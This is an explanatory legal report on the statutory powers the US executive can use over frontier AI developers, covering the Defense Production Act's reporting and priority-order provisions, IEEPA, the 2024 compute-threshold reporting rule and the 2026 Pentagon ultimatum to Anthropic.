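# Existing US Legal Powers over AI Companies: What the Executive Can Do Without New Legislation

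## What the president needs before giving orders to a private company

Congress has not set up a licensing system for the most capable AI models. But the executive branch has older statutory powers over private business, and it has begun to apply them to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The best known of these powers is the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law on industrial supply for national defense. Others include export controls, the Invention Secrecy Act, security reviews of foreign investment, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the legal basis for most US sanctions.

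None of these gives the president a general power to command companies. The president can give orders to a cabinet secretary, who works for the president, but a private company has to obey only where the law requires it to. Power over a company must therefore come from the Constitution or a statute. A power that Congress gives the president or an agency by statute is called delegated authority, and it extends only as far as the statute's text.

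An executive order, which is a written directive from the president, does not create new power over companies. According to *Executive Orders*, a guide from Congress's research staff at the Congressional Research Service, an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power the president already has. Another Congressional Research Service report quotes a 1957 House committee as saying that executive orders generally govern officials and usually affect private people only indirectly. So when headlines say the president has "ordered" AI companies to do something, it matters which statute, if any, the order relies on. Some orders don't require companies to do anything. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models, for example, set up a voluntary route for giving the government early access, which The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes as state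 access without formal state control.

### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading case on presidential orders to private companies is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steel companies and their workers' union could not agree on a new contract, even with the help of federal mediators and a wage board. The union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before it was due to start, President Truman issued Executive Order 10340, which directed Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress twice, and Congress took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. They won in the district court on April 30 and in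 the Supreme Court on June 2, by six votes to three.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that the power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. The government did not claim to be acting under a statute. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions and called the Act's procedure too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected seizure as a remedy for strikes. The government's lawyers relied instead on the constitutional clauses that give the president the executive power, the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and the command of the armed forces. Black answered that keeping labour disputes from stopping production was a job for lawmakers,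 even in wartime. He reasoned that Truman's order carried out a policy set by the president, in a manner the president had prescribed, and that only Congress could make such a policy law.

Lawyers today rely less on Black's opinion than on the concurring one by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought that presidential power rises and falls with what Congress has done. He sorted the possibilities roughly into three:

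1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. Power is then at its maximum, and anyone who attacks the order carries a heavy burden of persuasion.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on abstract theory.
3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Power is then "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the order only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

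The steel seizure fell into the third category. Congress had not authorized it, and had not left the matter open either, because it had provided three other options: seizing plants that failed to fill compulsory government orders, condemning property under the Defense Production Act, and following the procedures of the 1947 labour law. Truman used none of them. With AI too, a statute that sets out a slow route with conditions can leave the government worse off than no statute would, if officials go around it.

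Most orders to AI developers will cite a statute, so the government will claim they fall in Jackson's top category. The dispute will then be over whether the statute authorizes the order, and the Supreme Court has recently made that harder for the government to show.

### How courts read a grant of power

Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance. A statute that only arguably covers the power is not enough. *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) gives earlier examples: permission to "waive or modify" student-aid rules did not let the government cancel $430 billion of student debt, and authority over safe working conditions did not allow a vaccine mandate for 84 million people.

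*Learning Resources* struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under IEEPA. Chief Justice John Roberts applied the major questions doctrine to the president directly and refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Three more reached the same result through ordinary interpretation of the statute, and three dissented. A developer can therefore cite Roberts's reasoning against an emergency order, but not as a holding. Roberts also stressed that only Congress has the power to tax, so the government can still argue that other foreign-affairs powers should be read more broadly. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the litigation risks of AI regulation, concludes that a federal approval system for AI models would undoubtedly raise a major question, citing private AI investment of more than $100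 billion in 2024. Whether an order to one company about one model would raise one is much less certain.

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, courts had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was a permissible one, even when the judges would have read the text differently. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's view can still persuade them, particularly if it is thorough and consistent over time.

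Officials still have the discretion that Congress gives them after *Loper Bright*. If the best reading of a statute is that it leaves a choice to an official, the court determines the limits of that choice and checks that the official reasoned properly within them. Judges also still defer to officials on facts and policy. A company will therefore usually do better to argue that the statute doesn't authorize an order than that the order is unwise.

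### What there is to control

Arguments about the limits of a statute depend on how developers build and sell their models. Researchers and engineers design a training method and write the code for it. They run that code on large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that the developer owns or rents from a cloud company. Training repeatedly passes huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The resulting numbers, called the model weights, are stored as computer files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model.

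Developers of the strongest models generally keep the weights private and sell remote access. A customer sends a request over the internet, the model runs on chips in the provider's data centre, and only the answer travels back. The provider can cut a customer off by closing their account. Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download, and after that nobody can recall the copies. Publication also has a legal effect, because the main US export rules generally do not cover software that its maker has made available to the public without restriction (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*).

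Each legal power takes hold of a different part of this business.

| Part of the business | Powers that may attach to it |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Export licences for hardware; rated orders under the Defense Production Act, which go ahead of other customers' orders |
| Unpublished model weights | Export controls on software and technology |
| Remote access | IEEPA, where a foreign interest is involved; export controls, though lawyers dispute the fit |
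| Staff and research | Export rules on releasing controlled technology to foreign persons inside the United States; secrecy orders on patent applications |
| Company records | The information-gathering power in section 705 of the Defense Production Act |
| Shares and investors | Foreign-investment review |
| Sales to government | Contract conditions; exclusion of a supplier as a security risk |

Frontier developers depend on cloud contracts, chip purchases and energy deals, so an order to a supplier can constrain them as much as an order to the developer itself. Mark and Scher think that a generous reading of the Defense Production Act might let the executive require cloud companies to prioritize customers the government has vetted, or to refuse those it hasn't. They doubt that the Act would support a direct ban on publishing model weights.

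### Five questions for any order

Someone who has to draft such an order, or decide whether to obey it, can test it in this sequence:

1. Which statute? The answer should be a particular section, in force on the day, and the official who signs must hold the power. Congress renews much of the Defense Production Act for fixed terms, and the term it set in 2019 ran to September 2025, so anyone relying on the Act has to check what Congress has done since.
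2. What triggers it? Some powers require a declared emergency and others a formal finding. For much of the Defense Production Act a link to "national defense" is enough, and Congress has stretched that term to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.
3. What can it attach to? A power over exports is no power over domestic sales, and a power to collect records is no power to stop a product launch.
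4. What procedure does it require? Before the government can pay subsidies under Title III of the Defense Production Act, for example, the president must make certain determinations that Bullock and colleagues note nobody else can make.
5. What does the Constitution forbid? Congress cannot authorize what the Constitution rules out. The usual objections are free speech under the First Amendment, and due process and compensation for taken property under the Fifth.

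Suppose the president orders a developer to stop giving a research institute in a hostile country remote access to an AI model, because the institute is using the model to prepare cyberattacks on American hospitals.

The natural statute to use is IEEPA. According to the Supreme Court in *Learning Resources*, it requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes primarily from outside the United States. Foreign preparations for cyberattacks should meet that test. The power covers dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the institute's paid subscription very probably qualifies. But IEEPA exempts trade in informational materials, and the developer could argue that a model's written answers fall under that exemption. The president need only declare a national emergency before acting by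 instructions or licences. Ending the emergency is much harder for Congress, which needs a joint resolution and, in practice, a majority large enough to override a veto.

An order must also comply with the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a language model's output counts as protected speech. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to cover a model's algorithms and text that people produce with its help, but probably not its weights. They also think the courts would accept a government approval scheme for access if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government bore the burden of justifying a refusal. An order that cuts off one foreign user because of that user's conduct is far less restrictive than such a scheme, so the courts would probably uphold it.

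Now suppose the president extends the order to every customer in the United States. The statute, the emergency and the paperwork are the same, but the order fails on the third question because a developer's contract with an Ohio insurance company does not normally involve any foreign interest. Or suppose the institute keeps its access and the developer has to pay the Treasury a fee for each foreign account. That fee would conflict with *Learning Resources*, in which six justices found no power to raise revenue in IEEPA's list of verbs.

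### Which powers looked most useful in 2024

In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues surveyed existing law for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, and concluded that it could not support a full system for tracking and licensing AI chips, the training of frontier models and their release. They ranked the Defense Production Act first among partial substitutes, followed by the Export Administration Regulations (the Commerce Department's rules on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses), IEEPA, conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection powers. Foreign-investment review, the Atomic Energy Act and section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 ranked lower. Section 606(c) authorizes the seizure or shutdown of electronic devices in a national emergency, possibly including computers and servers, but they thought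 its use unlikely. They did not estimate any power's odds of surviving a lawsuit, because too much would depend on the details of the order.

The ranking measures usefulness for licensing, which is only one of the things a government might want. The survey's table omits the power to exclude a supplier from government business and the power to impose secrecy orders on inventions, either of which can do a company serious harm. Specialists also disagree about the top-ranked power, the Defense Production Act. President Biden's 2023 order used the Act to make developers report on their models, and critics argued that the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found that argument legally dubious as an objection to the reporting rule. Mark and Scher, who were considering government approval of model releases, largely accept it and think the litigation risk is too high to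 depend on the Act. Both can be right, since collecting information requires much less authority under the Act than controlling a release.

The survey's predictions are now more out of date than its legal analysis. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025. Bullock and colleagues had thought the government was unlikely to use the Defense Production Act's priority powers to steer developers away from dangerous work, because recent administrations had been reluctant to use those powers fully. Officials have since tried or threatened to use several of the powers the survey lists. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models, and in June the government used an export directive to restrict access to the company's Fable 5 model.

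## Requiring AI developers to report on their models

Officials need to know what a model can do before they decide whether the government should restrict or buy it, and the developer usually knows first. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the president demand this information from "any person". The president may require reports and record-keeping, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony, as "necessary or appropriate" to administer or enforce the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

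Section 705 does not require a declared emergency. Before the government uses it, someone with authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The power lasts while the Act is in effect and, according to the section's wording, for two years afterwards. But a note in the Code points to a separate termination clause for section 705, so officials should not count on the two extra years.

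### How the government runs a survey

President Obama delegated the power to the Commerce Department in 2012, in Executive Order 13603. Commerce passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls. BIS and its predecessors have surveyed industries under section 705 since the mid-1980s, and BIS published its procedure in the Federal Register (2015):

1. BIS settles the scope and purpose of the survey and checks that the questions do not duplicate data it can already get.
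2. The White House budget office reviews the questions under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Nobody has to answer a survey covered by that law unless it carries a valid control number from the office.
3. BIS sends the survey with a deadline. A recipient can ask for an exemption or for more time, generally two weeks at most, but the deadline stands until BIS agrees.
4. If the recipient refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena. If that fails, the government can ask a federal district court for an order, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt.

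The questions can cover research, customers, suppliers, finances and business strategy. A company cannot leave a question blank because of a confidentiality agreement with a customer. BIS can also survey universities, non-profits and companies several transactions away from the product it is studying. A study of frontier models could therefore include chip suppliers, cloud companies and outside testers.

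Willful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier AI developer, but the prison term and the risk of contempt are serious.

BIS treats every answer as confidential. Officials may publish or disclose answers only if the bureau's head, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, determines that withholding them is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. The law is less clear on sharing answers between agencies. A paragraph that Congress added in 1953 for price-control records expressly restricted passing them to other agencies, but Congress deleted it in 1992, and the remaining text refers only to publishing and disclosing. BIS often runs surveys at the request of other departments, so a developer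 providing security details has good reason to ask in writing who will see them.

### From Executive Order 14110 to the 2024 surveys

BIS's previous assessment of the AI sector dated from 1994, according to Bullock and colleagues. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, directing the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act to collect information from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

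Companies had to report on:

- their training activities and plans, and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Another part of the order (Federal Register, 2023) dealt with cloud companies' foreign customers and relied on IEEPA, which, unlike section 705, requires a foreign connection.

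The order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 training operations, which are individual calculations such as additions or multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Three days later, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard. By September, Commerce had collected the first responses from major AI developers and computing providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

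### The rule that would have made reporting permanent

On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed replacing the single survey with regular reports. The draft rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have added a section 702.7 to the bureau's survey regulations, requiring a company to email BIS each quarter if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify one. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

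BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the new respondents would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. The draft covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and any person located in the United States.

BIS took comments until October 11, 2024, and had not finished the rule when President Trump took office on January 20, 2025. That day, Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148. The proposed rule had not become law by July 20, 2026, when the survey rules in the eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's regularly updated online copy of its trade regulations, still ended at section 702.6.

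The rescission removed the instruction to survey AI developers but left BIS's power to do so intact. BIS had cited the Act, the 2012 delegation and the 2023 order as its authority for the draft. Only the 2023 order is gone, and the general survey rules remain in effect. As long as the Act is in force, BIS could send developers a new survey without another executive order.

### Would a training run have counted?

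A developer can estimate the size of a training run from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak that the run achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second at its peak:

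| Chips | Utilisation | Days | Operations | Reportable under the 2024 draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 40% | 90 | 7.8 × 10^25 | No |
| 25,000 | 40% | 120 | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 25,000 | 30% | 120 | 7.8 × 10^25 | No |
| 100,000 | 40% | 30 | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes |

In the second row, 25,000 chips at 40% utilisation perform 10^19 operations per second, and 120 days contain about 10.4 million seconds, so the run crosses the threshold on day 116. At 30% utilisation, the same chips would stay below the threshold for all 120 days. The draft required notice of runs planned for the next six months, but a company only learns its true utilisation once a run is under way. A developer near the threshold would therefore have been wise to notify BIS even if it was unsure the run would cross it.

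The draft counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a developer who counted them as one would have halved the total and wrongly concluded that the second run was exempt. The draft defined training to include later fine-tuning as well as the initial run, but did not make clear whether a company had to add up the operations from all stages.

Under a separate test, a cluster was reportable if it had fast networking between its machines and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, regardless of utilisation or whether its owner ever trained a model on it. The 25,000 chips fall well short of that threshold. A cluster of 100,000 would equal it exactly, so adding one more chip would have made the cluster reportable.

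### Was this safety regulation under another name?

Critics objected that the government had used a power to study industry in order to regulate AI safety, and they could cite officials' own statements. When the surveys began, the White House adviser Ben Buchanan told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the draft rule, it called the information vital for ensuring that models "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability".

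Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues this objection in detail. Section 705 allows only inquiries that help administer the Act, which Mehra reads as meant to keep goods and services critical to defense available. Presidents have used the Act for weapons production, energy and pandemic ventilators. AI is not in short supply, so she concludes that the reports mainly served to prepare future regulation. She would require a concrete "nexus" between the questions and defense needs, rather than just a possible benefit. She takes this test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, an appeals court decision about presidential power over government purchasing.

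The history of shortages is not enough to support Mehra's argument, because the 2003 sentence authorizes studies of what an industry can do without requiring anyone to show a shortage first. BIS has surveyed sectors as broad as information and communications technology. Mehra also cites aims such as preventing discrimination and labelling AI-generated content, but those come from the order's general statements of purpose, and BIS did not rely on them to justify its rule.

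BIS gave a defense reason for each group of questions. It wanted to know how many companies were building these models, and what kinds of models they were building, to decide whether the government should stimulate development. Reliability tests would show whether the armed forces could use a model where mistakes could kill people, and security details would show whether an enemy could disable or manipulate it. Results of tests for dangerous capabilities would help the defense industry prepare for adversaries with similar models. The first three reasons are straightforward, but the fourth is easier to abuse because an official can describe almost any safety question as preparation for hostile use.

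The objection is stronger against the permanent rule than against the January survey. Bullock and colleagues, who reject the main arguments against the order's legality, still found indefinite reporting unusual because earlier surveys had been snapshots. They also note that President George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude inappropriately on business owners and workers. BIS described surveys as "one-time exercises" in its 2015 Federal Register notice.

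None of this is strong evidence about what the statute means. Bush spoke eleven years before Congress expressly authorized industry studies, and the BIS phrase comes from a passage estimating the effect on small businesses. The statute mentions regulations, reports and recordkeeping, all of which fit repeated reporting at least as well as a single questionnaire.

Mehra also suggests that the costs of compliance and product delays could trigger the major questions doctrine. BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year may be too low, but even ten times as many hours would cost a tiny fraction of the $430 billion of student debt in the Supreme Court's earlier case. A court would probably uphold a single survey with a documented defense purpose. It is less certain to uphold a standing duty to report, though the text favours the government there too.

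No court has ruled on the point. Nobody had sued by the time Bullock and colleagues wrote in July 2024, and the order was revoked six months later. The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Mehra accepts that a president could require developers to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She asks for an identified threat and a tangible defense need. An official drafting a new survey could meet most of her objections by writing down which defense decision each answer will inform and leaving out any question whose answer would inform none.

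### What a report cannot do

Section 705 lets the government obtain information about a model but not approve or delay its release. Under the 2024 draft, a developer could have notified BIS on April 15, received its questions a week later and released the model that same afternoon, with almost all of the 30 days left to reply. Even an alarming answer would not have given BIS the power to stop the release. Mark and Scher conclude that the government would need new legislation to hold models back until it approves them.

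The 2023 order also did not make companies run particular tests. Companies were to report the results of relevant red-team tests, so a developer that ran few tests had little to report. The government could try to get around this by arguing that model weights are "property", which it has the power to inspect, and that officials may therefore examine the model themselves. The wording leaves room for that argument, but a developer would answer that inspecting a thing is different from operating it. BIS's draft did not try this approach.

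Voluntary cooperation could also give a developer grounds to resist a later demand. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order, lets companies voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a model before they release it to other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company that had done so could argue that the government already holds adequate data on the model, in which case section 705 would not allow BIS to demand it again. BIS would answer that its rules count only data available to the bureau itself, and that the results of another agency's classified tests may not be available to it.

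## Compelling a developer to supply or change its model

Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the government more power than section 705, which only lets it obtain information. Under Title I, the government can make a company fill defense orders before other orders, and it may be able to make a company accept work it does not want. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use Title I against Anthropic, which had refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models for two purposes.

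Section 101(a) of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4511(a)) lets the president:

- require a company to perform contracts needed for national defense ahead of its other contracts;
- require anyone the president finds capable of performing such contracts to accept them;
- control how companies distribute materials, services and facilities, "upon such conditions" as the president thinks national defense requires.

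Officials routinely use the priority power, including for software and IT services, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). Compelled acceptance and allocation are largely untested. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

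The president does not have to declare an emergency before using Title I of the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The report presents these findings as conditions for any use of Title I, but section 101(b) requires them only for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. An order to one developer to serve one government customer probably does not need them.

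### In force until December 11, 2026

Congress has recently renewed the Act for very short terms. Most of it, including Title I, expired on September 30, 2025, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's alert *Defense Production Act Lapse*. The lapse lasted into November, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. In December 2025 Congress moved the next expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, so Title I was in force when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic.

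Section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, printed in the Congressional Record on September 1, 2026, set the current expiry date by replacing "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in section 717(a) of the Defense Production Act. The House passed the measure that day and it became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. As of December 5, 2026, Title I is in force with six days left. Agencies are still writing rules under it. In early December the Interior Department issued an interim rule on priority and allocation orders for energy, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026).

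Title I lapses after December 11 unless Congress extends it again. During a lapse, the government could not issue new orders under Title I, but it could still sue or prosecute over earlier violations because the U.S. Code expressly preserves those cases. Commerce's priority rules also rest partly on the Selective Service Act, a narrower law on supplies for the armed forces that does not expire with the Defense Production Act.

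A bill in Congress, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031 and narrow Title I so that the president could use it only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. A version that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill would also limit controls on the civilian market to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days. Under such a law, the Pentagon would have had to connect its demand on Anthropic to a particular emergency, and a contract dispute would not have been enough.

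### From order to delivery

The Commerce Department's Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 C.F.R. part 700) sets out how the government places a rated order, which a supplier must generally accept and fill ahead of other customers' orders. The rules, as reprinted on the trade regulation site CustomsMobile, assign food, energy, health resources, civil transport and water to other departments. Commerce handles the remaining industrial resources, which would ordinarily include AI services and computing capacity, and has authorized agencies such as the Pentagon to place rated orders themselves for approved programs.

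1. The agency gives the order a rating, either DO or the more urgent DX, and adds a code for the program it supports, such as A7 for defense electronics and communications. Suppliers must put DX orders ahead of DO orders, and both ahead of ordinary work.
2. The order must contain the rating, a delivery date, an authorized person's signature and a statement that the order is certified for national defense use. "As soon as possible" does not count as a delivery date. A threat or a press statement is not a rated order.
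3. The supplier accepts or rejects the order in writing within 15 working days for a DO order or 10 for a DX order, and gives reasons for any rejection. For emergency preparedness, the order can set a deadline as short as 12 hours, or 6 hours if a hazard has already occurred.
4. If the supplier cannot meet the delivery date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. Commitments to ordinary customers are not an excuse.
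5. After accepting, the supplier reschedules other work as far as necessary and uses the same rating to buy what it needs. A developer that rents its chips would place a rated order with its cloud company, which would then have to put that order first too.
6. If the supplier falls behind, it must tell the customer immediately, explain why and give a new date.

Suppliers may refuse a rated order on five grounds:

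| Ground for refusal | How it might arise for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment | An agency rejects the usage policy that other customers accept |
| The supplier does not supply the item or perform the service | An agency wants a version of the model that the developer sells to nobody |
| The item is only for the supplier's own use, and it has filled no orders for it in two years | An agency wants an internal test version without safety training |
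| The buyer, other than the US government, makes the item itself | A rival developer with a defense contract orders access to the model |
| Accepting would break another order under the Act or related laws | Commerce has already committed the same computing capacity elsewhere |

A supplier can rely on these grounds only if it treats its customers alike, and the grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". If Commerce directs a developer to accept an order anyway, the developer loses its protection under the regulations and has to argue that the Act itself does not authorize the demand.

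Willfully disobeying an order is a crime under section 103, punishable, like refusing a section 705 survey, by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. Rozenshtein thinks a developer would most likely comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. He takes this from Charlie Bullock, who led the 2024 survey of existing powers.

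Commerce can use allocation orders to reserve a supplier's capacity, limit how much of something a company may use, or direct a company to do something or stop doing it. Under eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*, a company must comply with every such order except as the rule specifies, and may not raise its prices in response. But Commerce's policy in eCFR's *Allocation Actions* is to use these orders only when supply is insufficient. The rule is meant for cases where rated orders would not meet defense needs or would severely disrupt the rest of the economy.

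### Who pays when a developer breaks its other contracts

Section 707 (50 U.S.C. 4557) protects a developer from damages and penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act. This would cover a developer that could not serve a bank as promised because a rated order took up half of its computing capacity. The protection remains even if a court later declares the order invalid, so a developer can obey first and sue afterwards without risking claims from its customers. Section 707 is also exempt from the Act's expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service noted in February 2026.

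The best-known court rulings on compelled supply concern who bears the losses. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued an aircraft maker over late deliveries during the Vietnam War. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the maker could be excused to the extent that it had put military orders first, even where officials had relied on informal requests. In *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), the same court considered whether lawsuits over COVID-19 infections among meat-plant workers belonged in federal court. Tyson argued that it had kept its plants open at the government's direction, but the court found that the government had strongly encouraged Tyson without compelling it. *Glenn* did not interpret section 707, but it still gives a developer facing an informal demand reason to ask for a written order that cites the Act.

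Section 707 does not require the government to cover a company's losses. In *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military under the Act asked the government to reimburse them for what they had paid to settle veterans' claims. The Supreme Court ruled against them, reasoning that section 707 gives a company a defense against claims but no right to reimbursement.

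Lawyers also disagree about whether section 707 covers injuries caused by a product that the government forced a company to make. *Defending the Producers*, an article from an association of defense lawyers, argues that it should but acknowledges contrary interpretations. A model that the military uses without the developer's restrictions could contribute to deaths, and the developer would be unwise to assume that section 707 would fully protect it.

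### How far earlier governments went

During the Korean War, the government used the Act to ration aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. The rationing affected whole industries, but it distributed materials that producers already made and did not require them to develop new ones.

The pandemic orders came closer to requiring a company to make something new. On March 27, 2020, President Trump directed the health secretary to use section 101 to require General Motors to accept and prioritize contracts for ventilators, which the company did not normally make. By April 8 the government had a rated contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators, worth about $489 million. The Trump and Biden administrations also used the Act to redirect vaccines, test kits and medical supplies to domestic use.

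Trump's directive to General Motors to make ventilators under the Defense Production Act offers only limited support for compelled production. GM had already started preparing to make them with Ventec, a medical manufacturer, before he signed it. The company disagreed with the White House about price and speed, but it did not refuse on principle or ask a court to decide whether the Act covered products outside its business. The directive shows that officials have read the Act broadly, but the case does not show whether a court would accept that reading.

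### The ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026, however, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (called the Department of War since September 2025), issued an AI strategy memorandum requiring all the department's AI contracts to include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Under that language, the military could use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's own policy prohibits it.

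On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. He warned that if it refused, the government could use the Act to compel it. Rozenshtein notes that other leading developers had reportedly already agreed to the terms for unclassified work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to them for classified work as well.

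The Friday deadline was much shorter than the Act's ordinary procedure allows. If the Pentagon had served a DX order that Tuesday, Anthropic would have had until March 10 to answer, or until March 17 for a DO order. Only an emergency-preparedness order could have required an answer by Friday, and a disagreement about contract language does not seem to justify one.

Anthropic refused, and Hegseth issued no order under the Act, so no court had to decide what Title I would have allowed. The government instead moved to stop using the company's products and designated it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since an order under the Act would imply that the military needed Claude. He also argued that Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behavior.

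The answer depends on whether the Pentagon would have ordered faster access to the existing service, the same model without the contractual restrictions, or a retrained model.

### Faster delivery of the existing service

The government has strong legal authority to get quicker or more reliable access to a model. If the Pentagon already buys access to a model and needs twice as much capacity by June 1, it can place a DO order for that capacity at the usual price. If the developer cannot otherwise meet the date, it must slow service to commercial customers or turn them away, and section 707 protects it from their claims.

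The regulations still limit such an order. An agency may not order more than it needs or require delivery earlier than it needs. The developer may not use the rating to buy equipment or expand its plant without specific permission, so a rated order for model access would not automatically give it priority in buying chips for a new data centre. The developer also may not charge the government more than comparable customers or impose worse terms.

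A rated order gives a customer priority over others waiting for a service. That priority would not have resolved the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because the Pentagon already had the service and objected to the conditions attached to it.

### The same model without the usage restrictions

Rozenshtein thinks the most likely demand was for Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government would argue that this is the same product, because the weights and capabilities stay the same and only the contract changes. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody unrestricted access. If Anthropic is right, the government would be demanding a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow.

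Anthropic could also rely on the right to refuse a buyer who will not meet "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Its restrictions were in a contract that the Pentagon had signed, and it had maintained them since it entered the defense market. The government's best reply is that the phrase refers to commercial matters such as price, credit and delivery. On that reading, a steel company could insist on payment within 30 days but could not decide which weapons the army makes from its steel. The regulation has no definition that settles the point. A developer's argument is stronger if it applies the same policy to every customer, without waivers.

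The second sentence of section 707 helps the developer a little. It forbids suppliers to impose different terms on priority orders than on other comparable orders, which suggests that a priority customer normally gets the same terms as everyone else. The government can answer that this rule protects it from worse terms but does not stop it from requiring better ones. Commerce could also remove the right to refuse, leaving the developer to rely on arguments about the Act itself.

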